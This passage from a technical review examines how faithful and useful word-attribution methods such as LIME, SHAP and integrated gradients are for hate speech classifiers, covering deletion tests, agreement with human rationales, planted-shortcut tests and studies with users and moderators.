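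The misogyny benchmark fits this reading, since it also used normally fine-tuned BERT models and integrated gradients did badly there too. But integrated gradients came first, ahead of LIME, in an earlier experiment on sentiment classifiers that Böck and colleagues cite. That experiment checked whether the weights in a sentence added up to a number with the right sign. The check particularly suits integrated gradients, because its weights add up by construction to the difference between the score and its baseline.

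### SHAP against LIME

Few experiments on hate speech compare SHAP and LIME directly. The largest is by Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*. They used 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments, half of them offensive, and two traditional classifiers that work on TF-IDF values, a random forest and XGBoost. They chose the words to delete in three ways: a fixed number of top words, all words above a minimum weight, or the top words up to a total weight. Instead of tracking the probability for each comment, they measured how far the classifier's F1 score fell across the test set. These are the lowest F1 scores that each kind of deletion produced:

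| Words deleted | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Chosen by SHAP | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Chosen by LIME | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Marked by annotators | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Random | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Random, but not marked by annotators | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The random baseline is a real strength of this design. Deleting random words already costs almost 0.2, so a fall on its own proves little, but both SHAP and LIME clearly do better than chance. (For LIME on the random forest, another table in the paper implies 0.51 instead of 0.48.)

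The evidence that SHAP beats LIME is weaker. With the random forest, the test deleted an average of nearly 12 words per comment for SHAP and about four for LIME, from comments that average 12 to 15 words. Deleting more words could explain the whole difference. The XGBoost result is better evidence, because both averages are about four words and SHAP is still ahead. It isn't clear, though, that these averages come from the same settings as the lowest F1 scores.

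Carvalho and colleagues also find the words selected by SHAP and LIME more faithful than those annotators marked. That comparison is uneven because annotators marked words only in offensive comments, while SHAP and LIME also selected words to delete from harmless ones.

They treat an accuracy of 50%, the level of random guessing, as a sign of success, but this target is too modest. If deleting the right words reversed every decision, a classifier that had been right 79% of the time would be right only 21% of the time. F1 is also an indirect measure of faithfulness. Deleting the words that caused a mistake can correct it and raise the F1 score, so the method scores worse for explaining the error accurately.

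These results may not hold for BERT. SHAP has a fast algorithm for models built from decision trees, which Carvalho and colleagues used, but for BERT it has to estimate the weights from masked copies of the text. Carvalho and colleagues also report that the creators of the same dataset had earlier tried SHAP and LIME on transformer models for Portuguese and found that the best classifiers did not yield faithful rationales.

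The direct evidence for BERT comes from ferret, whose developers ran both methods on a BERT-based classifier trained on HateXplain and averaged the scores over ten hateful posts. SHAP and the plain gradient had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. SHAP's token scores also correlated best with the effect of deleting each token separately (rank correlation 0.41).

Ten posts are too few to rank the methods, and LIME may not have been working properly. In the library's sentiment analysis example, a classifier gives "Great movie for a great nap!" a probability of 0.92 for "positive". LIME gave both occurrences of "great" negative weights and gave "nap" the largest positive weight. LIME scored 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.53 for sufficiency, while SHAP scored 0.41 and 0.09. LIME should easily identify "great" as important in a seven-token sentence, so the problem may be how the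 library ran it.

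## Can those tests be trusted when methods disagree?

Two attribution methods can rank the words of the same post very differently. Qureshi and colleagues measured this on English and Hinglish posts using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. The highest value, about 0.45, was between attention weights and gradient × input, which multiplies each token's gradient by its input values. Those two methods agreed on the order of about 73% of pairs. LIME's correlations with the other methods were near zero or negative, so its ranking agreed with theirs no more than a random one would.

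Qureshi and colleagues attribute this to LIME's use of whole words. Sampling noise from LIME's 128 copies would also pull its correlations towards zero, and the methods may have explained different classifiers.

Noise cannot explain all the disagreement, however. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, gave LIME and Kernel SHAP enough copies for stable results and still found severe disagreement on text. They applied six methods to an LSTM that sorted news sentences by topic, and compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words had the same rank in both lists. That measure is harsh, because a single new word at the top of one list can move all the others down a place and reduce the agreement to zero, even though the lists share ten of their eleven words. But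 the correlations across all words were also modest, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for Kernel SHAP.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements in their work. In a separate study, they showed people conflicting explanations of a model that predicts reoffending and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

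Some disagreements don't need resolving because the methods measure different things. For example, the toy classifier Model B gives a high score to any text that contains "hate" or "women". In "I hate women", deleting "hate" alone doesn't change the score, but the word's SHAP value is 0.4 and its LIME weight at the default bandwidth is 0.33. All three results are correct by their own definitions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline, a set of perturbations and a rule for scoring texts with hidden words. It recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output and assign weights to the same units. Comparing LIME weights for words, measured in probability, with SHAP values for tokens, measured in log-odds, fails both checks.

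Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are faithful either. LIME and SHAP, for example, both fail to distinguish Model A, which needs both words, from Model B. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between methods part of a network's training objective. This may spare users some confusion, but it changes the classifier and doesn't rule out such shared failures.

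### Texts the classifier has never seen

Removal tests may not reliably show which of two conflicting explanations is better. A post without its key words is an out-of-distribution input, so the score may change simply because the text is odd.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider the usual form of this objection too weak. For a particular trained model, removing the words did change the score, whatever the reason. They object instead that people expect a word weight to reflect what the classifier learned from its training data, when the score on texts unlike that data also depends on the random numbers training started from and on settings the designer chose.

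Their clearest example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. If the mask token is the baseline, every explanation compares a word's score with the score for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the labelled data. Two such models could agree on every real word, and the explanations could still give each word a different weight in one model than in the other.

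Hase and colleagues then tested five ways of removing words on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and sentence pairs. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and treated the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the remaining text was to the model. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with the mask token or blocked the network's attention to them. Deleting the tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best method. Averaging over replacement words suggested by a language model often lowered it by over 10 points more, though this ought to give the most natural texts.

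That last result may reflect the test more than the method. If the language model fills a gap in a bad review with "wonderful", the classifier can reasonably change its answer. Accuracy can therefore fall because of new content as well as odd text.

### Methods that resemble the test

Deleting one word and recording how far the score falls is itself an attribution method, called leave-one-out. A test that deletes only the top word repeats this calculation, so no method can beat leave-one-out on it.

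Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed how far this resemblance can decide a contest. They compared leave-one-out with two other methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. One of them, Marg, replaces a word with alternatives that BERT considers likely. The other, HEDGE, replaces the rest of the sentence with padding and looks at what the remaining words do alone. Higher scores are better in all three tests:

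| Test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace the top words with BERT's suggestions | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replace the unimportant words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method does best on the test that works most like it does. A deletion test still shows which explanation best predicts the effect of deletion, so Ju and colleagues go too far in concluding that nobody should use such tests to compare methods. But a deletion test can't show which explanation is the most faithful in general. LIME and SHAP both work by removing words, as do the tests that provide nearly all the evidence for their faithfulness on hate speech. Part of their lead over attention and gradients may come from this resemblance.

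One can also skip the explanation method and search directly for the words that give the best score. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) does this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with results as good as LIME's or better. Hase and colleagues used a cruder search, drawing random sets of words and keeping the one that scored best. With the same limit on computation, this beat LIME's sufficiency score in nine of ten comparisons. Anyone who still prefers LIME's explanation must therefore want something the score does not measure.

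### Scores from different classifiers

Comprehensiveness has a different maximum for each classifier, as Models A and B showed. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates that this happens even without interactions between words. It compares two linear models with four inputs each, where the correct weights are the coefficients. The coefficients are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing the inputs in order of importance lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. The average for the second is 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer inputs.

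Real classifiers differ more. On short restaurant reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and 0.8 for a BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order in which the words could be removed, so the limits are usually approximated with a search that keeps only the most promising orders. Keeping five orders was enough on four of the five datasets tested. For a 23-word post, that takes about 2,600 runs of the classifier, fewer than LIME uses for one explanation at its default settings. The fifth dataset, of news texts, needed 1,000 orders, which would take over half a million runs for a post of the same length.

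Rescaling often changed which classifier appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it hardly changed the ranking of methods on a single classifier. The correlation between the old and new method rankings was between 0.81 and 0.99. This objection therefore does not invalidate the comparisons of LIME and SHAP on one classifier.

Researchers still compare raw scores between differently trained classifiers. *Disagreeing Rationales* does so for ten training schemes on HateXplain, using attention weights as the explanation. One scheme has the lowest comprehensiveness of the ten (0.260) when the test removes whole tokens, but ranks sixth (0.475) when the test weakens each token according to its attention weight. Without the limits for each classifier, neither rank is much evidence about faithfulness. Rescaling scores to those limits would not remove the out-of-distribution problem, because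 the limits come from the same kind of damaged text.

### Replacing words with fluent text

One reply to that problem is to replace the important words with others that leave a natural sentence. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) has a language model rewrite the words that an attribution method ranks highest, and records how many of them must change before the label flips. A method scores better if fewer words have to change. The study used 200 film review sentences to check whether three such rewriting models and four simpler ways of removing words all ranked the attribution methods alike.

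They largely agreed for a model fine-tuned on the task. For a general instruction-following model without that training, only the three rewriting models agreed with one another. Most hate speech classifiers in the experiments on LIME and SHAP are fine-tuned, so this result is mildly reassuring about the simpler tests. It is also consistent with Ju and colleagues' findings, because rankings can correlate well overall even when the top two methods swap places.

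However, agreement between the rewriting models doesn't prove that they are right. They could share the same learned associations, and the result still depends on which words they insert.

*ICE* (2026) assumes that every way of removing words has its own side effects, so it uses more than one. One test deletes words, and another replaces them with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding any that strongly indicate a label. For hate speech, this filter would have to exclude slurs, because otherwise the replacements could make a harmless post hateful. An explanation that does well in both tests has better support than one that does well in only one, but both tests could still mislead in the same direction.

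### Training the classifier on masked posts

Masked posts are no longer unusual inputs if the classifier is also trained on them. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text with most of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but it made the classifiers much more robust to missing words. Accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the ways of removing words almost disappeared.

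Comprehensiveness scores often got worse. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, LIME's score fell from 52 to 36 points, and the random search's fell from 56 to 32. Hase and colleagues explain that fragments that push the confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find on an ordinary classifier. A high score on such a classifier may partly reflect its erratic behaviour on strange texts.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed this into a full test for RoBERTa:

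1. During fine-tuning, leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, in the other half.
2. Check statistically that the network's internal values on masked test texts look like those on masked validation texts.
3. Mask the top tenth of the tokens, recalculate the weights for what is left, and repeat until nothing remains.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking tokens at random.

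The recalculation in the third step matters when words can substitute for each other. In Model B, leave-one-out gives both "hate" and "women" a weight of 0, but after either word is removed, recalculating gives the other a weight of 0.8.

The special training did not reduce accuracy on any of the 16 datasets. On film reviews, leave-one-out beat random masking by 51.6 points, measured as the area between the two accuracy curves, and integrated gradients beat it by 31.8. Gradient × input did slightly worse than random masking. When Madsen and colleagues ignored the signs of the weights, which distinguish words that support a label from words that oppose it, leave-one-out's lead shrank to 16.6 points. Attention weights have no sign, so comparisons between LIME and attention may partly reflect this disadvantage.

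Leave-one-out still resembles the test because both mask words, but odd inputs no longer explain the result. LIME and SHAP were not among the nine measures, which had to be fast enough to run on entire test sets. The approach also requires training a new classifier, and its results may not hold for one that a platform already uses. For hate speech, this training could also teach the classifier to treat a group's name as a sign of hate, for example if "I hate women" produces the training copy "women" with the label "hateful".

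### Planting a shortcut

Researchers who know in advance which words a classifier uses can judge explanations without removing words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues arranged this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) by inserting invented tokens into copies of real texts in the training data and letting those tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, one token meant "toxic" and another meant "not toxic". In a harder version, these tokens counted only if a third token was also present. In the last version, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

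They then trained one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, the first was right almost every time and the second half the time, as if guessing. The first classifier must therefore have been using the planted tokens, and a faithful method should rank them at the top. The table shows the average share of the planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity:

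| Method | One token | Token plus context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| LIME, 100 copies | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gradient × input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

LIME found the single token every time when it had enough copies. With two planted tokens it scored 0.59, which is poor because a method that always finds one and misses the other scores 0.5. This is a serious weakness for hate speech, where a good classifier should react to hostility combined with mention of a group, as Model A does. The results are also a reason not to run LIME with only about 100 copies to save time.

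The simple gradient did best, but only for BERT. For an LSTM trained on the same toxicity data, it found the single token 37% of the time, while LIME still found it every time. The gradient's weights are also all positive, as in the misogyny benchmark.

A planted token might not affect the score much if it points to the label the comment would have received anyway. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with shortcuts that reversed the original label and got very similar results.

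They did not test SHAP, and each result comes from a single training run. The planted rules are also cleaner than anything in real data. An invented token that determines the label is easier to detect than a classifier's slight tendency to score posts higher when they mention Muslims. The test checks whether a method ranks the right words first, but not whether their weights are the right size or how often the method makes a harmless word look like a shortcut. It is most useful to someone who suspects a particular kind of shortcut. They can plant one like it in their own data, see which method finds it, and then use that method on the real classifier.

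### Faithful to which changes?

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the choice of test into the definition of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful only relative to a given model, a stated family of interventions (such as masking any one token) and a tolerance. It must meet two conditions. Under agreement, the weights must predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within the tolerance:

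|observed change − predicted change| ≤ tolerance

Validity requires that the model's training covered the altered texts. This definition comes from a Guide Labs project to train language models that fill in masked text, but it can also apply to classifiers.

Suppose that Model B had seen masked posts in training, and that the predicted effect of masking several words is the sum of their weights. If the family contains only maskings of single words, the leave-one-out weights of 0 and 0 are exactly right, while SHAP's 0.4 and 0.4 are each wrong by 0.4. If it contains only the masking of both words, SHAP correctly predicts a fall of 0.8 and leave-one-out predicts none. If it contains both kinds of change, no pair of weights is exact, and the best choice, 0.27 for each word, is wrong by up to 0.27. For Model A, the best choice is 0.53 for each word, with the same maximum error. Under this definition,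 researchers don't have to name one of the two methods the most faithful, and they can report the error that no set of word weights can avoid.

An ordinary BERT classifier, fine-tuned only on complete posts, fails the validity condition for masking, so no explanation of that classifier could count as faithful to the effects of masking, however well it predicted them. The condition seems too strict for an auditor who cannot retrain the classifier and wants to know what it does when users leave out or disguise a word. That auditor is asking about the altered posts themselves, whether or not the classifier saw any like them in training.

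## Do the highlighted words match the reasons people give, and do they help people?

People often run LIME or SHAP on a hate speech classifier to check that it flags posts for the reasons a person would give. The HateXplain dataset makes this comparison possible because it includes human rationales, the words annotators marked as reasons for their labels. A close match shows that an explanation is plausible to people, but not that it is faithful to how the classifier works. Only experiments with people can show whether the explanation helps them.

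### Three ways to score the overlap

Mathew and colleagues took their measures from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of text datasets in which annotators marked the evidence for each label. Suppose annotators mark "hate all women" in "Honestly, I really hate all women". LIME ranks the words in the order "women", "hate", "honestly", "all", "really", "I", and the software highlights the top three.

Token F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of highlighted words that annotators also marked, and recall is the share of words annotators marked that the software also highlighted. Both are 2/3 here, so token F1 is 0.67.

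Intersection over union (IOU) compares unbroken stretches of text. It divides the number of tokens that two stretches share by the number in either one. A highlighted stretch matches if its IOU with a human-marked stretch is above 0.5, and IOU F1 combines precision and recall over these matches. LIME's three words are not next to each other, so each is a separate stretch. "Hate" and "women" each cover only a third of the marked phrase, so neither matches and IOU F1 is 0.

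The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) needs no cut-off, because precision and recall are calculated as each word in the ranking is added. Only "honestly" is in the wrong place in LIME's ranking, so the area is about 0.9.

One explanation can therefore score 0, 0.67 or 0.9. IOU F1 suits LIME and SHAP badly, because they rank single words and often skip one in the middle of a phrase. The name also has more than one meaning. *Disagreeing Rationales* gives a formula that pools all the highlighted words in a post and then calculates 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU). In the example this is 2 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67, and for any single post it equals token F1. (The paper reports different values for the two measures, so its code presumably does something else.)

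### Accuracy and overlap

Mathew and colleagues found that their most accurate classifiers did not have the best overlap with human rationales. These are their results for LIME:

| Classifier | Accuracy | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-GRU | 0.627 | 0.167 | 0.385 | 0.648 |
| BiRNN | 0.595 | 0.162 | 0.361 | 0.605 |
| BiRNN with attention | 0.621 | 0.162 | 0.386 | 0.650 |
| BiRNN trained on rationales | 0.629 | 0.174 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
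| BERT | 0.690 | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.747 |
| BERT trained on rationales | 0.698 | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.722 |

The finding depends heavily on the measure. With LIME, the two BERT models have the lowest IOU F1 but the highest token F1 and AUPRC. The most accurate model, BERT trained on rationales, overlaps slightly less than ordinary BERT on every measure. The best overlap in the study came from attention weights rather than LIME, in the BiRNN trained on rationales (IOU F1 0.222, token F1 0.506, AUPRC 0.841). But that network was trained to direct its attention to the words annotators marked, and the test measures overlap with those same kinds of markings.

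Five words picked at random from a typical HateXplain post would have a token F1 of about 0.23, so LIME on BERT does twice as well as chance. This strengthens the suspicion that Mihaila and colleagues ran ordinary LIME with an unsuitable setting when they found it worse than chance on 50 posts from the same dataset.

A classifier can choose the wrong label even when the highlighted words match the ones people marked. Annotators called one antisemitic post hateful, and LIME showed BERT relying on several of the words they had marked, but BERT labelled the post only offensive.

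Results in other languages are similar. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* gives token F1 scores for LIME and SHAP on four transformer models, using Brazilian Instagram comments. All eight scores lay between 0.67 and 0.74, and SHAP scored higher than LIME on three of the four models. The highest score came from SHAP on PTT5, although BERTimbau was the best classifier. These scores are higher than the English ones partly because the comments are short, which makes overlap by chance more likely. Arshad and Shahzad (2024), in *Understanding hate speech*, also report that strong classifiers had poor overlap on nearly 12,000 Urdu posts.

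### Disagreement between annotators

All these scores use the human rationale as the right answer, but annotators often mark different words. *Disagreeing Rationales* measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha is 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the rationales on HateXplain, and 0.75 and 0.62 on the Brazilian comments, which two experts annotated.

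The average IOU between two people's rationales is 0.35 on HateXplain and 0.67 on the Brazilian comments. (The paper prints the Brazilian dataset's name for both figures, but the lower one is evidently HateXplain's.) A typical HateXplain annotator would therefore fall below the 0.5 threshold when compared with another annotator. An IOU of 0.35 corresponds to a token F1 of about 0.52, not far above LIME's 0.468 on BERT. The comparison is rough because the two F1 figures are calculated differently, but there may be little room for any method to do better.

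One post in the paper, an attack on supporters of immigration, shows how much depends on how researchers combine the annotators' rationales. Two annotators labelled it hateful and marked six and five words respectively. The third labelled it offensive and marked eight, including "idiot", "refugees" and "culture", which neither of the others had marked. A majority rationale keeps only the six words that at least two people marked, so it drops "idiot", the only plain insult. A graded rationale keeps all nine words that anyone marked and weights each by the share of annotators who chose it, so "idiot" gets a weight of one third.

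A classifier trained on majority rationales highlighted exactly the six words that most annotators marked, and one trained on graded rationales highlighted all nine words that anyone marked. If only the majority's words count as correct, the first classifier has an IOU of 1 and the second has 0.67. If all nine count, the scores swap.

The choice between majority and graded rationales also affects results for the whole dataset. In one training scheme, the network is first trained to predict hidden parts of the human rationale. It had an IOU F1 of 0.141 and an AUPRC of 0.745 with majority rationales, and 0.498 and 0.435 with one version of graded rationales. Across about ten training schemes, the correlation between the two measures was 0.01, so readers of a paper that reports only one can infer almost nothing about the other. The highest IOU F1, 0.557, came from a classifier trained on randomly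 sampled tokens. If those tokens were sampled from whole posts and not just from marked words, that score cannot reflect any knowledge of the annotators' reasons.

The number of annotators who must mark a token for it to be kept can also vary within a dataset. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales* keeps a token if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale marked it, which means two annotators when three gave rationales but only one when two did. Arshad and Shahzad discarded the rare posts on which the annotators' rationales had no words in common, which makes the annotators appear to agree more than they did.

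People also disagree about finished explanations. *Disagreeing Rationales* asked five people to rate explanations of 40 HateXplain posts from 1 to 5. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, two people gave the highlighted words a 4 for plausibility, and the others gave a 3, a 2 and a 1.

### Doubtful labels

A rationale can't be more reliable than the label it justifies. The classifier in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales* disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts, or 31%. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed these posts and judged 335 of the labels to be problematic. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group, some labelled hateful had no clear target, and the labels did not distinguish consistently between offensive and hateful posts.

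The 335 posts make up 17% of the test set. Removing them raised the classifier's accuracy from 0.696 to 0.814 and its IOU F1 from 0.539 to 0.561. The higher accuracy is weak evidence that the classifier is better than it seemed, because removing errors from a test always raises the score. The reviewers looked only at posts on which the classifier and the label disagreed. The classifier may also have learned the annotators' mistakes and repeated them, so the reviewers would have needed to check a sample of the other 1,325 posts too. According to the paper, some of the 335 cases may be legitimate disagreements.

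Wrong labels directly affect the overlap scores. If annotators label a hateful post normal, it has no rationale, so an explanation gets no credit for highlighting the hateful words. If they label a harmless post hateful, an explanation scores well only if it highlights the words they marked to justify the wrong label.

### Training on human rationales

Several researchers have tried to improve overlap by showing the classifier the human rationales during training. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales* does this with one of BERT's attention heads, the components that decide how much each token draws on the others. BERT has 12 in each of its 12 layers. Training minimises

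classification error + α × attention error

where the attention error is the average squared difference between the head's attention to each token and a target of 1 for marked tokens and 0 for the rest. The head's attention then serves as the explanation. As α rose from 0 to 100, IOU F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572 and token F1 from 0.122 to 0.678.

This is a large improvement in plausibility, but it shows little about the classifier's reasons. The starting value of 0.019 comes from a single head that nobody had trained to explain anything. Training any other head in the same layer worked about as well, with IOU F1 between 0.528 and 0.551. The classifier's own F1 score stayed between 0.67 and 0.69, with no clear trend. The classifier may have adopted the annotators' reasons, but the results are equally consistent with one head learning to copy the annotators while the other 143 worked as before.

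One of the paper's examples suggests that the trained attention head may just have learned which words annotators tend to mark. In "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants", the untrained head attended most to "you", "go" and "back", while the trained head gave 84% of its attention to "hate" and "all". The paper counts this as progress because annotators had marked those words, but the hostility is in "go back to where you came from", and the writer denies hating all immigrants.

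Comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, was 0.417 with α at 10 (the paper's main setting), compared with 0.436 for LIME on Mathew and colleagues' ordinary BERT and 0.500 for LIME on their BERT trained on rationales. These are different classifiers with different maximum scores, so the small shortfall is weak evidence either way. Comparing the same head before and after training would be more informative.

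LIME offers an independent check because it uses only the classifier's scores, not its attention. If training on rationales made a classifier rely more on the words annotators marked, LIME's overlap with those words should rise too. In Mathew and colleagues' experiment, the token F1 for this overlap rose slightly for the BiRNN, from 0.386 to 0.407, but fell for BERT, from 0.468 to 0.452. For BERT, at least, there is no sign that the training increased reliance on the marked words.

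*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* leaves attention alone. It trains the classifier to give the correct label a high score when it sees only the marked words, and a low score when it sees random words from the same post. It then measures overlap with LIME and SHAP. These are the LIME results on hateful and normal HateXplain posts, in percentage points:

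| Classifier | Change in accuracy | Change in AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| BERT-Mini | −0.8 | +2.5 |
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF values | −9.4 | +7.0 |

The gains for the two neural networks are small and probably overstated, because the researchers trained a range of classifiers for each row, with different balances between the two goals, and picked one by hand after seeing its test results. Comprehensiveness fell by 0.03 to 0.10. The sufficiency score improved, which is unsurprising for classifiers trained on rationales without the surrounding text.

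The same paper discusses Jacovi and Goldberg's ethical objection from 2021 that if developers optimise explanations to be convincing, users may trust a classifier whose real reasons are different. The paper's answer is that its training changes the classifier and never adjusts the explanation method. This is a good answer for LIME and SHAP, which can still expose a classifier that relies on the wrong words. It doesn't work for a trained attention head, because the training adjusts the explanation itself.

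### Predicting what the classifier will do

One practical test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict the classifier's output. Böck and colleagues ran this test in an online questionnaire about their classifier for counter speech, meaning replies that oppose hate. Participants read five YouTube comments and guessed the classifier's label for each, first from the text alone and then with highlighting from LIME, integrated gradients and the attention-based GlobEnc. The highlighting improved accuracy by at least 12.9%. Integrated gradients helped most, by a margin of 2.9%.

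Participants' confidence did not rise with their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 3.6 without an explanation, 3.5 with GlobEnc, 3.0 with LIME and 2.7 with integrated gradients, the most useful method. In a second task, with five other comments, participants rated LIME highest for understandability, trustworthiness and three other qualities, so preference is a poor guide to usefulness.

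The questionnaire used only five comments, and the paper doesn't state how many people took part. Everyone saw the plain text first and then the same comments three more times, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The classifier had labelled all five comments correctly, so anyone who recognised counter speech could predict its output without understanding the classifier. The questionnaire also couldn't show whether highlighting exposes mistakes, because it didn't include any.

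Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, did study an unreliable classifier. They asked people to predict whether others would consider a post toxic, showing them the classifier's advice and explanations that attributed its output to parts of the text. They report in the title that the explanations did not help people notice when the classifier was wrong. This task is harder and more realistic than the questionnaire's, since a moderator needs help most when the classifier makes a mistake.

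Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid (2026), in *User‐Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code‐Mixed Hindi–English*, compared three explanation methods with ten participants. The participants did prediction and "what-if" tasks, marked the words that justified their own predictions and commented on the explanations. The study found integrated gradients more consistent and plausible. Qureshi and colleagues had instead found LIME the most plausible on Hindi-English posts, where its highlighting matched the annotators' far better than any other method's. The two studies used different classifiers and posts, and ten participants are too few to settle which finding is right.

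### Trust in fluent explanations

In the master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) asked eight people to judge 100 classified posts under four conditions: BERT's label alone, an explanation written by a GPT language model, a GPT explanation based on BERT's label, and a GPT explanation based on both the label and SHAP's token weights. They rated each for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness on five-point scales, giving 9,600 ratings in total.

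All three kinds of written explanation got higher ratings than the label alone, and adding SHAP weights raised the faithfulness ratings by about 0.17 points. But trust hardly depended on whether the label was right. Ratings for wrong classifications were 96% to 98% as high as for correct ones. A moderator who reacted the same way would gain confidence from the explanations without getting better at spotting errors. There were only eight raters, so the exact percentages may not hold for other people.

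Aziz also concludes that people cannot tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, but the evidence doesn't support this. The conclusion rests on a correlation below 0.03 between participants' ratings and true faithfulness, which the thesis defines by the words that HateXplain annotators marked. That definition measures plausibility, so it remains unknown whether the ratings were related to what BERT computed.

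### Professional moderators

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, ran an experiment with 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tagged phrases. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and as a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and used every block of posts in all three.

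| | With policy rule | With tagged phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators significantly faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators significantly slower | 28% | 12% |
| Moderators with no significant change | 52% | 52% |

The tags saved moderators 7.4% of their time, or roughly 18 minutes over 800 posts at an average of about 18 seconds per post. The three moderators who slowed down had all seen the tags in their first batch, when they were still getting used to unfamiliar posts. Accuracy didn't change significantly in either condition. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tags, and most said they looked at the policy text only when in doubt.

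About 10% of the posts broke no rule, and another 10% came with a deliberately wrong explanation. Moderators stayed accurate on these posts too. Calabrese and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which wrong explanations changed crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful. Professional training may protect moderators from bad explanations, but 80% of the explanations here were right, and a less reliable system might have misled them more often or made them ignore its explanations.

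The experiment didn't test LIME or SHAP. Its tags came from human annotations, because the best available model for producing them had an F1 score of only 53%. The tags also give each phrase a role, whereas a LIME or SHAP weight gives a word only a direction and a size. *BiasX* (2023) went beyond highlighting too, and found in experiments with over 450 participants that written explanations of the prejudice a post implies helped people recognise subtly toxic posts.

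The tags explain why a post breaks the rules but don't show how a classifier scored it. That may be enough for a moderator who has to judge the post, in which case plausibility is a sensible goal. Someone auditing the classifier needs a faithful explanation, even if it looks odd. Even in moderation, LIME is not an obvious substitute for the tags, since about half of the words it highlighted for BERT on HateXplain were ones annotators had not marked.

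## Can word weights reveal bias against groups named in a text?

Hate speech classifiers often flag harmless posts for naming a group. If a word such as "Muslims" appears mostly in hateful training posts, the classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of hate. *Lost in Moderation* (Pohlmann, 2025) analysed five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black". They flagged too much content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people and missed hatred expressed in coded language.

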